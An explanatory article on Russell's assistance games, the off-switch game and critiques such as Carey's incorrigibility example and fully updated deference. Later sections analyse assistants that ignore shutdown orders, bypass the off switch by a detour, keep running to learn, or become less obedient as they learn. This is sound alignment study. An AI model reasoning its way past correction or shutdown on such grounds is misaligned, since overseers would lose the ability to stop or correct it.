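# Assistance Games: Stuart Russell's Remedy for Wrongly Specified Objectives

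## Why Russell rejects fixed objectives, and the game he proposes instead

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on something together. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows the function that computes it. The machine has to work out that function from what the person does, and be useful in the meantime. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the model with three Berkeley colleagues in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They called the model by the paper's title, usually shortened to CIRL, but Russell has since switched to "assistance game".

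Russell thinks the way engineers have built AI systems since the 1950s is flawed, and he proposes assistance games as a replacement.

### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the usual approach the standard model. People choose an objective and write it in a form a machine can use, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner gets a destination and a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes the cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Both are based on the idea that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this definition goes back to the beginnings of the field.

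The definition came from thinking about people, and it works for them because they pursue their own objectives. A machine pursues whatever objectives someone gives it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls it a mistake to apply the definition to machines, because the outcome then depends on how well that person specifies the objectives.

The myth of King Midas shows how a fixed objective can go wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell calls it the King Midas problem when a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given and that objective was wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry in 1960, when he wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) applies Russell's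 term to badly thought-out prompts for advanced AI systems.

Russell's textbook gives a more everyday example, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat. A designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up some dirt. The robot's best policy is then to clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor, and repeat this forever. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, but its reward function counts acts of cleaning, while the owner wanted a clean floor.

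Russell's claim is about machines that can do a great many things in a world nobody has fully described. For a vacuum robot, it might have been enough to reward the clean floor. But Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that no one can list every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are. His argument is a judgment about likelihood rather than a proof, and he allows that the standard model is fine where people can specify the objective completely, as in chess.

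People sometimes write an objective without noticing. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), the slides for a talk, gives the example of image classifiers, which engineers typically train to minimise a loss that treats every mistake as equally bad. This loss penalises labelling a person as a gorilla no more than mixing up two breeds of dog. Engineers who leave it as the default are therefore building in a false assumption about human values.

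Russell's favourite large-scale example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its usual objective is to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. The software can do this by showing people things they like, but Russell argues that it can also do it by changing the people, since a user with more predictable tastes is easier to supply with items they will click on. In *Human Compatible* he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the more careful claim that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. The objective does create an incentive to change users, but it is much harder to determine how much of the world's politics that incentive explains.

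### Three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for building machines differently. Here they are in Russell's wording, with what each rules out.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." This rules out a machine with interests of its own, including an interest in surviving for its own sake.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This rules out treating any written objective as the complete and final truth about what people want.
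3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." This rules out giving the designer's specification the last word. Even a direct order is only evidence of what somebody wants.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell uses "behaviour" very broadly, to include people's choices, requests, commands, permissions and inaction, the objects they make and the social structures they live in.

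The second principle is the unusual one. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they kept assuming that it knew the objective perfectly. That assumption is harmless for puzzles and games, where the objective comes with the rules, but strange for a program that recommends medical treatments, where the preferences of the patient, family, doctors and insurers all matter and nobody knows them in advance.

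Russell's slides use an order to fetch coffee to explain how a machine so unsure of what people want can act at all. From the order, the machine learns that coffee is worth more to this person than it would otherwise have guessed, other things being equal. It learns little about the value of the furniture, the cat or the neighbours, but it doesn't need to know their value so long as it leaves them as they are. Leaving things alone is usually a good bet, because the world already roughly reflects what people have worked for. This answer seems right for coffee, but it has less to offer for tasks meant to change many things at once.

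Russell restated the case against fixed objectives in October 2026, just after OpenAI scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, because people take it to mean that the only solution is a perfectly aligned machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for compulsory government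 certification before a model reaches the market, as with airliners.

The regret applies to some of his own work. The 2016 paper presents CIRL as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem" and closes with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". That hope is hard to reconcile with calling perfect alignment unattainable. But the game doesn't depend on that hope, because the assistant does the best it can with what it has learned so far, whether or not it ever learns everything.

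### The game

The players are a human, H, and an assistant, which the 2016 paper calls the robot, R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant.
- T, the transition probabilities: given the current state and both players' actions, how likely each next state is.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It stays fixed throughout, and only the human observes it.
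- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the shared reward: a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀, a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The game begins with a draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players look at the current state and each picks an action. Both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The world then moves to a new state according to T, and the next round begins. The pair tries to maximise the expected total of discounted rewards.

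The assistant's policy may depend on past states and actions, but not on the reward it has collected. If it could see that reward, it could work out θ from it, and the game would be pointless. Instead, it has to learn about θ from the human's behaviour. It starts with the prior and updates it as it watches the human. Its probability distribution over θ at any moment is its belief.

Because the human and the assistant share a reward, both gain when the assistant understands the human better. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, so nobody has to program in either goal.

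Here the game differs from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method that Russell helped to invent. IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL alone to learn what people value and then act on it. A robot that watches someone in the morning will learn that she wants coffee, and if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for her. This first flaw is easy to repair by making the machine's objective to maximise the human's reward and letting it learn what that reward is.

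The other, harder flaw is that IRL assumes the person is going about her business efficiently, as if no one were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot is left on the heat too long, while a good pupil would ask what the steam button does and try making a cup, even if the result is undrinkable. Standard IRL can't account for this behavior because none of it is optimal coffee-making.

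The hidden-goal model that Fern and colleagues published in 2014 is closer to an assistance game. In it, too, an assistant helps a person whose goal it can't see. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the difference is that Fern's model treats the human as part of the environment, so only the assistant adapts. In an assistance game the human also adapts, and she may do something that makes no sense on its own because of what the assistant will conclude from it.

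Assistance games partly resemble the principal–agent problems of economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee. Much of that theory is about managing the employee's own desires. The assistant has no desires of its own, so all the difficulty in an assistance game arises because the assistant doesn't know what the human knows.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper uses a small game to show why a person should teach the assistant and not merely perform the task. A human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches, then takes its only turn, in which it can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

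Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, maximising the reward from her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that assumes expert behaviour correctly concludes that θ is below one half, but it can't tell how strongly she prefers staples. Its average estimate of θ is now 0.25. At that value 90 staples would be the best option, so it makes them, but to her they are worth only 45.90. If she had made one of each, the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

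| Human makes | Worth to her | Assistant then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

So she should give up 0.02 units on her own turn to gain more than four on the assistant's. Making staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values she makes one of each. An expert in the paper's sense would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5.

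In some games, if the assistant assumes that the human is an expert demonstrator, the human does better by not acting as one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption, on which IRL systems rely. The violation is harmless in this example. When θ is 0.49, the assistant wrongly takes "one of each" to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, but this belief still leads it to the right action. That outcome isn't guaranteed in a bigger game.

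Deliberate teaching adds little to the average total. Averaged over the uniform prior, the teaching policy earns about 69.3 and the expert policy 69.0. If the assistant saw nothing, it would make 50 of each, and the average total would be 51.5. So nearly all of the benefit comes from the assistant watching a person act on her preferences. The small gain from teaching is concentrated among people whose preferences are nearly balanced.

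The gap was easier to see in a larger test, set in a grid world. A demonstrator steers the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then has to act alone from a random position. The expert demonstration heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. The instructive demonstration also visits the other good areas. An algorithm produces it by balancing the reward along a path against how well the path reflects the places the true reward function makes worth visiting. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with 3 features and again with 10, the instructive demonstrations beat the expert ones on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. An algorithm played the human throughout, so the experiment shows that teaching helps, but not whether people actually teach this way.

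### What the assistant has to remember

These games sound very hard to solve. Each player's best action depends on the other's policy, and the assistant's information is a growing history of both players' actions. For cooperative games in general, where each player may have private information, the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent makes decisions step by step without seeing the whole state. That agent is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if θ is below 0.446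 make staples, if it is above 0.554 make paperclips, otherwise make one of each". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator's hidden state doesn't need to include the players' histories. It consists of only the world state and θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The assistant doesn't need to store who did what and when, because its probabilities over θ already include all the useful information from the past.

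The reduction has two problems. The coordinator must choose among rules that assign a human action to each value of θ, and with three actions and only ten possible values of θ, there are already 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. The bigger problem is that the coordinator is hypothetical. The reduction finds the best that the pair could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, but real people don't adopt policies this way. The paper calls this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leaves open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

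The last result applies once the human has had her turn in the paperclip game and the assistant will get no more evidence about θ. The assistant's best policy is then provably to maximise the average reward function under its belief, which in this game means acting as though θ were equal to its mean estimate. If the demonstration left it thinking that θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it acts exactly as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

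An assistant in this position is still uncertain, but the uncertainty doesn't affect what it does, so it is a standard-model machine with an averaged objective. Russell accepts in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about the objective can be averaged away if it can't be resolved, which leaves an ordinary problem with a definite objective. He replies that the averaging is invalid when the machine can still acquire evidence, since it may then be better to ask, wait, or do something small and watch the reaction. For him, the main difference between the two models is therefore that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. Without that information, the assistant makes the 90 staples at θ = 0.49 without asking or waiting first. The best-known claim about assistance games, that an uncertain machine will let a person switch it off, depends on the same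 condition.

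## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes an assistant defer

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A plan that includes disabling the off switch therefore scores higher than the same plan without it.

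Some people disagreed, arguing that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the subject kept coming up when Russell talked to other AI researchers, and that the Berkeley group wanted to make the point about incentives with very simple mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues did this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which they published at a conference in 2017. The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision.

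### Three moves

The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and switching the assistant off is worth 0. The human knows U. The assistant, which moves first, has only a belief about U and aims to get the human as much value as possible.

| Assistant's move | Human's move | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | None | U |
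| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Announce the action and wait | Allows it | U |
| Announce the action and wait | Switches the assistant off | 0 |

The game lets the machine choose whether the human can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that the game is meant to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, so it has to include a way to do that. The "act at once" option stands for any such way, from disabling the button to keeping people away from it.

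Let π be the probability that the human allows the action, which can depend on U. The assistant's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the assistant's belief. E[πU] is what it expects from waiting, since it gets U when the human allows the action and nothing otherwise. The other term is the best it can expect without her: E[U] from acting, or 0 from switching itself off. If Δ is positive, waiting is the best move.

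### Why waiting can't hurt if the human chooses well

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is positive and switches the assistant off when U is negative. If the assistant waits for her decision, the result is U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Acting at once gives U in both cases, so it does harm when the action is bad. If the assistant switches itself off, the result is always 0, which loses the value of a good action. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, whatever the assistant believes, and it is strictly better than both if the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

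For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. The incentive to wait is therefore 4.

The argument still works if the assistant is 99% sure that the action is good. The assistant then has little to gain from waiting, but nothing to lose.

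Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem about the value of information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under this theorem, someone who maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by the rules of probability can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells Russell's example, in which an assistant called Rob wonders whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

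A shutdown carries this information only if it depends on whether the action is good. Lightning could also switch the assistant off, but it is equally likely to do so whether the action is good or bad. In the example with +10 and −20, a rational human switches the assistant off 20% of the time, and waiting is worth 8. If lightning switched it off 20% of the time instead, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The assistant would do better to protect itself from lightning and act, which is worth 4.

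The machine in the off-switch game has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, which is the main difference from an earlier model by Nate Soares and colleagues. In 2015 they looked for a way to make a machine corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent them. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human in that model is in effect a source of random shutdowns, and the best one can do is make the machine indifferent to the switch.

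### A certain assistant has no reason to wait

Now suppose that the assistant is certain of U. If U is positive, acting is worth U and waiting is worth πU, so Δ = −U(1 − π). If U is negative, the best alternative to waiting is switching off, which is worth 0, so Δ = πU. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.) In both cases Δ is never positive, and it is zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. So an assistant that is certain of U is at best indifferent between waiting for the human and deciding without her, and if there's any chance that she will choose wrongly, it prefers to decide without her.

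That is harmless if the assistant is both certain and right. But an assistant that is certain and wrong does the same calculation and gets the same answer, and it is the one people most need to switch off. The game therefore supports Russell's case against fixed objectives, because a machine that takes its objective as given is certain of it by design.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, got the same result in a version where the assistant has to learn its belief from data. The human first reports her preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these to estimate her utility function, then chooses whether to act, defer to her or do nothing. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred.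 Assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, and calculating that uncertainty more precisely made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use a model that provides no measure of its own uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network, for this task.

### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the human in the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −20, chooses wrongly with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Acting is still worth 4, so the assistant defers only while e is at most 1/3.

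The limit gets much stricter as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, with no mistakes | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The limit comes from what the assistant would do if it could hear the human's answer and then act as it liked. At an error rate below 1/3, it would conclude from a "no" that the action was probably harmful enough to drop. Above 1/3, it would put the "no" down to a mistake and still expect to do good by acting. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from learning. Free information can't hurt an assistant that can ignore it, but an assistant that defers has given up that option. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that the assistant will be willing to listen, but guarantees obedience only when the human makes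 no mistakes. In Neth's variant of the hotel story, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the assistant's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the assistant believes and however the human errs. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the losses the human is expected to prevent outweigh the gains she is expected to block. The two kinds of mistake can therefore matter by different amounts. In the example, each percentage point of good actions wrongly blocked lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.08, and each percentage point of bad actions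 wrongly allowed lowers it by 0.04.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

π = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows she gets closer to tossing a coin. With β = 5, she wrongly blocks the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.97, so the assistant still defers comfortably.

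For a normally distributed (bell-shaped) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a general formula:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Its average over the assistant's belief roughly measures how well her choices track what is good for her. The formula multiplies this average by σ², the assistant's uncertainty, because her choices are more useful to an assistant that knows less.

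The second term is the expected loss from letting her overrule the assistant, if her corrections were random. She corrects the assistant when she goes against its best guess, by blocking an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The term multiplies the probability of a correction by |μ|, the amount the assistant would expect to lose each time if she made corrections regardless of whether the action was actually good.

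Suppose the human is rational and μ = 4 and σ = 12, the mean and standard deviation of the +10 or −20 example. The first term is about 4.53 and the second about 1.48, so Δ is about 3.05. If the assistant learns enough to halve σ, Δ drops to about 0.91. With a rational human, Δ stays above zero however small σ gets. With a human who makes mistakes, the second term can exceed the first. If she were, on average, more likely to block better actions, π′ would be negative and the assistant would never wait.

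### When refusing is right

The paper's example of a human who shouldn't get the off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. There is little doubt that the car should drive safely to school, so σ is small. The toddler may well press a big red button, but for reasons that have almost nothing to do with how well the car is driving. Both facts push Δ below zero.

Adults can be in the same position for a few seconds. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that someone who hasn't been watching the road needs time to take in the situation, and until then might do worse than the car would by following its own best guess. By contrast, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) say in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, it should let her.

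"Should Robots Be Obedient?" examines deference over many rounds. In each round a human orders the robot to take some action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, the robot can do better than by simply obeying, because it can learn what she wants from many orders and average out her mistakes. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best actions available. The more error-prone the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, but the longer this took, because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

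So a robot that never disobeys gives up some value. This result is uncomfortable because deference fades in the way that a designer who cares only about performance would want. The result also assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

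### What extra uncertainty costs

If uncertainty makes the assistant defer, a designer might want to add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by considering a designer who builds an assistant for a customer she hasn't met. She knows how preferences vary across customers, and the assistant will get a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She can make the assistant more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

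Making the assistant more uncertain about what the human wants strengthens its incentive to wait, but the human gets the most value when the assistant is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An assistant that discounts good evidence is worse at choosing what to propose, and the human can only approve or reject its proposal. The loss grows with the number of actions the assistant can choose from, so it is especially large for general-purpose assistants, where a strong incentive to defer would be most useful.

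### What the result assumes

The guarantee that the assistant will wait depends on all of these premises:

- **The assistant is trying to maximise what the human values.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a system a difficult open problem in its own right.
- **Its prior is right.** With a rational human, the prior only has to leave some chance that the action is good and some that it is bad. Once she makes mistakes, the exact odds matter, as the drop from 33% to 2% shows.
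- **The human knows what the action is worth.** She therefore has to know everything relevant that the assistant knows, a premise that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop.
- **She chooses well.** She needn't be perfect, but her error rate has to stay below a limit that shrinks as the assistant grows more confident.
- **There is only one round.** The assistant has no chance to learn from earlier decisions and so become harder to overrule.
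- **Asking is free.** Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results need this. In the example, the 80% assistant would put up with a cost of up to 4 for asking a rational human, but the 99% assistant only up to 0.2.
- **The human's decision is the only source of information about U.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point, that deference depends on where the assistant can get its information as well as on how uncertain it is.

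## Where deference breaks down

The shutdown result follows from its premises, so the debate is about whether a real assistant would satisfy them. The most damaging objection is that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong inside the machine, but the theorem assumes that nothing has. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a single programming mistake can remove the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

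### One wrong sign

In Carey's game, the assistant chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 if the reward parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the human knows which is correct. She tells the assistant what to do, and the assistant decides whether to obey. It assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

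Nine in ten assistants have the right formula and lack only the value of θ, as in the original theory. The tenth has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value of 1. This assistant is uncertain about θ and willing to learn, but nothing it could learn about θ would make the safe action look better. If the human orders the safe action, the assistant assumes the order is a mistake.

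Here is the best she can do:

| θ | Assistant | Probability | Value to her | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either kind | 50% | 2 | +1.00 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | 1 | +0.45 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, so she would do better not to play. If every assistant had the right formula, the game would be worth 1.5.

Suppose she also has an off switch, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. Once the assistant has started the risky action, but before it does any harm, she can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. The faulty assistant believes the action is worth at least 2, so it carries on rather than shutting down. The off-switch theorem applies only if the assistant leaves some chance that its action is bad, and this assistant is unsure only about how good the action is.

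Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order, whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action, and shut the assistant down if it starts on the risky one anyway. She gets 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. (She can do better still. If she lets the risky action go ahead when θ = 0, the average is 1.45.)

This works only while the assistant can't avoid the switch. Carey next adds a detour that leads to the same risky outcome but bypasses the state in which she can order a shutdown. The faulty assistant treats the risky action as what she wants and assigns a small probability to her pressing the button by mistake. Because the detour carries no penalty, that small probability is enough to make the assistant take it, and the game becomes a losing one again.

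### Paying the assistant to shut down

A designer might try rewarding the assistant for shutting down. Carey tries a reward of 100, more than the faulty assistant could expect from the risky action. The faulty assistant now shuts down, but the correct one does too, because 100 is also more than it could earn by working, and the human gets nothing from either.

Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the designer gives the assistant, when it is shut down, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In Carey's version, this reward is whatever the assistant expects once it has reached the state with the button. If the detour lowers the assistant's reward by 0.01, it goes to the button and lets the human shut it down, and she can get 0.9 again. If the detour raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it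 can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour and she can lose 50.

The designer could adjust the reward so that the assistant is also indifferent to the detour, but then nothing determines what it does. If the human broke ties, she would have to make every decision in situations where the assistant could shut down, because it would be indifferent in all of them. Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of giving the assistant any autonomy.

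*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a newer variant. The designer scores each action by what it would achieve if the machine could refuse shutdown without loss, then adds a small bonus for not refusing. The machine then gains nothing by accepting a loss to disable its switch. But its designers still have to make sure that disabling the switch involves some loss, and in Carey's game a difference of 0.01 was enough to decide whether it did.

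Carey matches these failures to four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible machine in 2015:

| A corrigible machine should | How the assistant fails |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Without hard-coding, the faulty assistant ignores the order |
| Have no incentive to stop people from pressing it | The faulty assistant takes the detour when it is free, or when it pays 0.01 under utility indifference |
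| Have no incentive to press it itself | With a reward of 100, even the correct assistant shuts itself down |
| Create other agents only if they also obey shutdown | The detour can also stand for removing the parts that carry out a shutdown, so the assistant needn't pass them on |

### What the switch should depend on

The obvious reply to Carey is that the faulty assistant was too sure of its formula. Suppose it had given the correct formula a 1% chance. Under its own formula, the human would order a shutdown only by mistake, with a probability of at most about 0.5%. Under the correct one, the human would almost always order a shutdown if θ = 1. A single shutdown order would therefore raise the probability of the correct formula from 1% to about 50%. The risky action's expected value would then be about −11, so the assistant would shut down.

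A little more doubt would have fixed this bug. Carey replies that designers would have to include doubt about everything that could matter. No computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values, so designers will have to use approximations, which can have bugs too.

The bug may also be in a part of the assistant that its uncertainty about values doesn't cover. Milli and colleagues had proposed a test for misspecification, in which the assistant obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts badly, the assistant defers to her from then on. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same action, but always performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the assistant scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial it performs the bad action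 forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that watches for shutdown orders and can override everything else, rather than on the whole system being free of critical errors. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, funded the work. In its announcement, *New paper*, MIRI draws the lesson that a machine that learns its objective still needs further lines of defence.

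Carey still thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, though the paper doesn't do it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does part of this by modelling the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which every option includes an instruction about shutdown.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that an assistant can lose its reason to defer just by learning, even if its reasoning has no bugs. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

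Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this breakdown with an assistant that has narrowed down what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples. Guessing has a 50% chance of being right, so it is worth 0.5. If the assistant lets people switch it off, they will make the right thing themselves, though perhaps less efficiently. If they would achieve 70% of what it could, shutdown is worth 0.7, so the assistant should allow it rather than guess. But it could also stay on, find out which they want, and make that, which is worth nearly 1.

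*Fully updated deference* points out that if the assistant can foresee that it will learn what it needs, it already has a reason to keep itself running, even if it hasn't learned anything yet. Making it impossible to learn what people want doesn't help. The case for deferring depends on people's behaviour reflecting what they want, and if it does, the assistant can learn from watching them. If no evidence could show what people want, the assistant ends up with an averaged objective, as in the paperclip game.

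None of this does much harm if the assistant's beliefs end up right. It would switch itself off whenever that was best for people, and anyone who tried to stop it at another time would be mistaken. The danger is that the true reward function may not be among the possibilities it considers. If it isn't, more evidence makes the assistant surer of whichever wrong answer fits best, and it will have an explanation for people's protests. Carey's faulty assistant starts the game in this position.

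Russell calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of control in *Human Compatible*. In an exchange with Yudkowsky printed by Astral Codex Ten, he replied that an assistant could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given everything else a probability of zero. He said it should start from a weak prior, and that it would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had things to learn. If the prior misses the truth but people lose only 0.1% of the possible value as a result, he argued, they are probably still far better off than without the machine.

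He also questioned the assistant's option of staying on to learn by watching people. He saw no problem with this if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it could do harm, for example because the assistant is blocking a railway line, then watching is an action that people might not want, and the off-switch argument gives the assistant a reason to ask them about it.

Yudkowsky answered that the assistant stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing but still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so the rule would have to be perfect the first time.

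The blog post notes that the main question is whether the assistant can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's 0.1% figure measures damage, and a small coding mistake, such as the single minus sign in Carey's example, can cause a lot of it. Russell's point about watching people has a similar weakness, because the assistant uses its own model to judge what is harmless.

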